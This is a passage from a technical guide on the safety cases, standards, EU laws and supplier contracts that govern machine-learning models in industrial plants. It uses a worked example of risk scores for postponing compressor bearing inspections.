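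Suppose an operator has 20 similar compressors and inspects the bearings of each one every 12 weeks. The operator wants to let planners postpone an inspection once, by up to four weeks, if the score has stayed below 0.2 for the past month. A separate trip stops the machine if vibration becomes dangerous. The operator will accept one postponement in 250 that leaves a developing fault in place. These figures are invented.

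Past inspections found a developing fault 2 percent of the time, or 20 times in 1,000. Suppose the model gives low scores to 882 of the 980 healthy machines. If it also gives low scores to three of the 20 faulty ones, three of the 885 postponements leave a fault in place, or one in 295. If it misses four faults, the rate is one in 222, which is too high. The model can therefore miss at most three faults in 20, or 15 percent.

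| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong postponement cannot disable the vibration trip | Separate sensor and wiring, regular trip tests | Well supported |
| Low scores reflect the bearing's condition, not the maintenance schedule | SHAP values, and reruns with the service date changed | Supported |
| A failed sensor cancels the postponement | Fault injection | Supported for the faults tested |
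| **The model misses at most 15 percent of developing faults** | **Nine past faults, all detected** | **Weakest claim: too few faults** |
| A low score at week 12 makes it reasonable to wait until week 16 | None yet | Unfinished |
| The claims stay true after changes | A rule for repeating the tests | Depends on the plant following it |

The second claim is there because of the pneumonia model, whose low risk scores for asthmatic patients were a result of extra care.

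The fourth claim is the weakest because the operator has recorded only nine faults in five years. To test the model fairly, the engineers trained it nine times, each time leaving out one fault and then checking whether the model detected it. It detected all nine. By the calculation used earlier for trips, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the model misses fewer than 28 percent of faults. To support the claim, the operator needs 19 faults with no misses. Fewer than two faults occur each year, so recording the other ten will take nearly six years.

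The operator could add faults from other plants, if it can show that their machines and loads are similar, or run damaged bearings on a test rig. It could also make a more modest claim. If the model misses 28 percent of faults, about one postponement in 157 leaves a fault in place. With fewer than 80 postponements a year, the model would miss about one fault every two years across all 20 compressors. Even if the trip had to stop a machine each time, the operator might accept the cost. It should then claim one in 150 instead of one in 250 in the safety case, and count the extra demands on the trip.

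The fifth claim has no evidence because crews have always opened the machines by week 12, so the records contain no bearings at week 15. The operator could start by postponing the work on five machines by one week, then extend the delay gradually. The model should keep scoring each machine during the delay, and the crew should come in at once if a score rises above 0.2.

The crew should also inspect a random quarter of the low-scoring machines on the original date. Otherwise, the operator could not tell whether a fault found at week 16 was already there at week 12, and so would not know how many faults the model was missing.

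### When the model changes

A safety case applies to a particular version of a model in a particular plant. The operator therefore needs a written rule that says which changes require new evidence:

| Change | What to repeat before relying on the model again |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | The tests on past faults, fault injection, and a period alongside the old version |
| A new sensor, or an update to the software that prepares the data | A comparison of old and new scores for the same machine, and fault injection |
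| A new type of bearing, or a heavier load | The check of the data, then trial running with every inspection on time |
| A longer postponement, or a new use for the score | The whole safety case, starting with the model's role |

The second row applies even to routine software updates because a new method of resizing photographs made the defect detector described earlier miss 26 percent of defects.

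Such a rule works only if the operator knows the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. In January 2026, they proposed treating the safety case as a document that the operator keeps updating with new test results and operating data. They provide templates for situations that older methods handle poorly, such as frequent updates and tasks with no agreed right answer. For those tasks, they suggest arguing that the system is no worse than what it replaces.

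This method would suit the language-model assistant that advises on the cooling-water pump. Plant staff may never agree on a perfect answer to every alarm, but they can compare the assistant's advice with what experienced operators recommended for the same alarms. Unless the operators' own advice was acceptable, the comparison cannot show that the assistant is acceptable. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a government system for evaluating tenders, a setting quite different from a process plant.

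### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

In 2006 a British military Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, warned that people who write a safety argument with the top goal "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can end up arguing for a conclusion they have already assumed. He also criticised consultants for producing GSN charts several yards long that became an end in themselves.

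Machine learning offers many opportunities for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that wants to postpone inspections can build its safety case entirely from genuine evidence by choosing the most favourable test data, the best-looking heatmap and the six months with the fewest problems.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the problem is how people use them. Ibrahim Habli, who later helped write AMLAS, and Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN, had warned in 2007 that a GSN diagram is only a picture of a safety case. That is a fair answer to the criticism of long charts, but a team can also write a biased argument in prose.

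A written argument exposes gaps that a test report can hide. The ventilator argument marks its goals for data and software as unfinished, and a reviewer of the compressor case can see at once that nine faults are too few. This helps only if someone independent reads the case and can reject it. Lee and colleagues give this job to government assurance bodies or accredited third parties. A plant could ask an engineer from another site to argue that the inspections should stay on schedule.

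The operator can also decide in advance what would prove its claim wrong. Formal verification tools similarly look for an input that breaks the property. For the compressors, the operator could suspend all postponements if an on-time inspection finds a fault in any low-scoring machine. With about 20 such inspections a year, a suspension would happen roughly one year in eight even if the claim of one in 150 were true. The operator would sometimes lose a few months of savings unnecessarily, but it would have agreed to that before it had any savings to protect.

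## What standards, laws and contracts require

An operator can write its own rule for suspending postponements and later relax it. Outside rules leave less choice, but much of what governments and standards bodies have published on industrial AI is advice, which a plant must follow only if a law or contract refers to it. European Union law binds suppliers and users, though most of the relevant parts take effect in 2027 and 2028.

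### Advice from seven countries

Nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK wrote the CISA guidance of December 2025. The guidance is voluntary.

The agencies list unreliability and lack of explainability as separate risks. If people can't follow a model's decisions, troubleshooting gets harder and recovery takes longer. An unreliable model may lead operators to act on false information and damage equipment or stop production. Because language models can generate plausible but false answers, the agencies write that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

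The agencies encourage operators to use interpretable models or explanation tools where possible, but say it is an open question whether such tools are adequate for these settings. The wafer audit and the proofs about attributions support that caution.

On reliability, the agencies tell operators to learn in which states a system fails, and to compare its false alarms with the number of real faults. Their worked example is less careful, because it requires false alarms to be "rare" but sets no limit on missed failures. In the example, a fictional company wants a model that detects generator failures 30 days in advance. It will count the project a success if downtime falls by 25 percent, maintenance costs fall by 15 percent and equipment effectiveness rises by 10 percent. In a year without a serious fault, a model that detects nothing could meet the cost target because planners skipped inspections.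 A plant that copies the example should add a maximum miss rate.

### Standards that describe and standards that require

The agencies also point out that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. An exception is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It is the source of the six usage levels described earlier (A1 to D). Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by causing a trip to activate more often.

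The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing safety standards. Class II also needs other methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, they know of no adequate methods. A short decision tree would probably be in Class I, while a large neural network would be in Class II at best.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a supplier to comply with. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification intended to provide requirements, guidance and examples. Specifications are also voluntary, but a buyer can make one binding by naming it in a contract, after checking which parts and editions ISO has published.

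DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), is a recommended practice from DNV, the Norwegian assurance company. Under it, the supplier and operator build a case from claims, arguments and evidence about the whole system, much like the safety case for the compressors. Whether that case needs an explanation or a failure rate depends on its claims. For example, it needs an explanation to support the claim that the planner can tell which bearing to inspect, but a count of missed faults to support the claim that the model misses at most 15 percent of faults.

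### Which European rules apply, and when

Two European laws matter most to industry. The AI Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers the safety of machines and their safety components. On 8 July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments to both, which took effect on 27 July. The dates are now:

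| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules for self-learning safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for safety components in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment |
| By 2 August 2028 | Additional AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

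The amendments delayed the high-risk rules but left the January 2027 date for machinery unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Any plant that uses AI, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it does not have to guarantee any particular level.

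Under the EU AI Act, an AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component in, for example, the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As amended, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, convenience or quality control are not safety components. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, however its supplier describes it.

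A model that detects dangerous pressure in a gas network and closes a valve is clearly a safety component. The compressor's risk score is harder to classify. If a planner uses it only to order extra inspections, and a separate trip protects people, the operator can argue that it is a maintenance tool. That argument is weaker if the score can postpone an inspection, because a missed bearing fault might wreck the machine and the definition of a safety component mentions property. The operator should settle the classification with a lawyer before changing how it uses the score.

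### What the AI Act asks of a high-risk system

The EU AI Act calls the supplier of a system the provider and the organisation using it the deployer. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases the transparency duty on concern about the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. Under the current text of *Article 13* (European Commission), a deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain the output.

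The supplier might meet this requirement with clear instructions on what a score of 0.8 means and when to disregard it. It does not have to attach a SHAP calculation to every alarm. Article 86 of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but it excludes critical infrastructure systems.

The duties on accuracy are more specific. The instructions must state the accuracy the supplier tested and the deployer can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to faults and errors, but it sets no minimum and prescribes no metric. A supplier could therefore state an overall accuracy of 98 percent, even though a model that never raised an alarm would have scored higher on the Porto metro's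 recordings. A buyer should ask for the miss rate, the false alarm rate, and the number of cases behind each.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also follow the rules on informing workers and their representatives, as the law firm Steptoe notes. None of these rules requires a trial of whether the overseers catch the model's mistakes, though the Siemens and chocolate experiments suggest that such a trial would be much more useful than a written description of the overseers' job.

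For critical infrastructure, the supplier normally checks and documents its own compliance, without an outside assessor. If the supplier follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised), authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

Some new installations will be exempt from these rules. If a supplier sold the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A gas company that installs such a system in 2029 may therefore have none of the Act's high-risk protections. Suppliers and buyers will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

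### Self-learning safety components in machines

Under the Machinery Regulation, an independent body must assess safety components before sale if they use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as the European Parliament's summary confirms. The same applies to a self-evolving safety system built into a machine, but the assessment covers only that system.

It is unclear which models this includes. Most industrial models learn during training and then stay fixed. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the regulation applies based on what a system can do, not only when it learns. Under this interpretation, a supplier cannot avoid independent assessment just by freezing its model before delivery. This is one company's interpretation, and Intertek may gain business from a broad one. Several industry associations asked for the assessment duty to start at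 least 24 months after official guidance is ready. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay, and the July amendments do not include it.

The regulation's technical requirements resemble the limits on the model discussed earlier. A self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. It must not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while learning, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour after sale.

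The regulation also comes closer than the AI Act to requiring an explanation. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why" in a form they can understand. For example, a mobile robot might report that it is about to reverse because a pallet blocks its path. The warning lets an operator step aside, but the stated reason may be only a plausible justification. The regulation requires the communication to be comprehensible but includes no test of whether the explanation is faithful.

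The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to this change and call the wait a two-year limbo. They describe a warehouse where a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person and does not apply the emergency brake. The driver gets no explanation, and there is no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

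The gap is smaller than it sounds, because the AI Act's rules for safety components in regulated products will not apply until August 2028 either. Machinery falls behind only if the Commission misses its deadline. From January 2027, if the forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, its manufacturer will also have to make it record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the record is only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The regulation gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see it, so Ståhl and Romani have a strong case on this point.

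### Aviation and other sectors

The Machinery Regulation does not cover trains, ships, mobile offshore units or aircraft already under aviation law, though it does cover some machinery mounted on trains and ships. It also excludes machinery made for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. Specialist regulators have to set the rules for what it leaves out.

In aviation, the July amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. An aircraft equipment maker therefore has no new duty until those rules exist. EASA has published guidance that asks applicants for evidence that the learning process produced a model that performs as intended, and for explanations suited to the people who use it. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

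Norway's offshore regulator was at an earlier stage. In 2025 it still had no reports of AI incidents, so it had little basis for deciding what failure rate to accept.

### Explanation, failure rate or both

None of the general texts sets a maximum failure rate for a model:

| Text | Does it bind? | Explanation | Failure rate | How to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | No | Encouraged where possible | Operators should know the error rates | No formal check |
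| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | One risk factor among several | No target for the model | Not applicable |
| DNV-RP-0671 | Only through a contract | Depends on the claims | Depends on the claims | An assurance case |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | From December 2027 | Users must be able to interpret the output | Stated accuracy, no minimum | Supplier's own assessment |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving safety components | From January 2027 | Planned actions and reasons, where relevant | No figure | Independent assessment |

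Numerical limits for safety functions come from older standards, such as the integrity levels in IEC 61508. A machine builder that wants to use a neural network in an emergency stop therefore has to meet a failure target written for conventional equipment and do the testing that target requires. Advisory models usually have no external target, so the buyer has to set one.

### What to put in the contract

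A contract can cover advisory models, older systems and information that the law gives only to authorities. It should also settle who is responsible if the buyer uses the model for something new. If a gas company buys a maintenance model and later connects its score to a shutdown valve, the company may take on the duties of a provider under the AI Act. The original supplier must then give the company documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably include that restriction, so a buyer with such plans should negotiate before signing.

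As test evidence, the supplier should report missed faults and false alarms separately for each fault type and operating condition, with the number of independent cases. The buyer should also have the right to run the model on its own recordings before paying in full.

A guaranteed miss rate is hard to enforce when faults are rare. Suppose the supplier promises that the model will miss at most 15 percent of faults, and the plant has nine faults in five years. To avoid penalising the supplier for bad luck, the contract might count four or more misses as a breach. A model that really misses 30 percent of faults would still have about a 73 percent chance of avoiding a breach. A limit on false alarms is much easier to enforce. With 20 compressors and a limit of one false alarm per 100 machine-days, the plant should expect no more than about six a month. Fifteen in a month would be strong evidence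 of a breach, unless one loose sensor had caused most of them.

**Known failure conditions.** The supplier should list the loads, sensor faults and machine types for which the model is unreliable or untested. CISA advises that suppliers also disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should require the supplier to report failures at other customers too, which it can do without naming them. Staff at a plant with two bearing faults a year learn slowly from their own cases, whereas a supplier with 50 similar customers may see about 100 faults a year.

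**Notice of model changes.** Thirty days' notice of a model change would give the plant time to repeat its tests. The supplier should have to give notice of every change it makes that would require repeat tests, including replacing a language model hosted by another company. It should also label each output with a version number and keep the old version available until the plant accepts the new one. An urgent security fix may have to be installed immediately, but the supplier can still report it the same day and help the plant return to its old procedure while the plant runs the tests.

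**Logs.** The agencies recommend recording the time, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI an identity separate from those of people and other machines. An investigator can then tell whether an operator or the model changed a setting. The plant should own the logs and be able to read them without the supplier's software. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for a plant that needs five years to collect nine faults. The plant should keep the scores and model versions for as long as it uses the system, even if it must discard some raw sensor data.

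**The right to switch the AI off.** Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA recommends that contracts specify when the operator can disable AI features, and that the operator control this. The plant shouldn't need the supplier's permission to switch the AI off, or lose its warranty by doing so. The contract should also guarantee that the rest of the product, including its alarms and manual controls, will keep working with the AI off. Before accepting the system, the plant should switch the AI off in a planned test and run on the fallback for a full shift.
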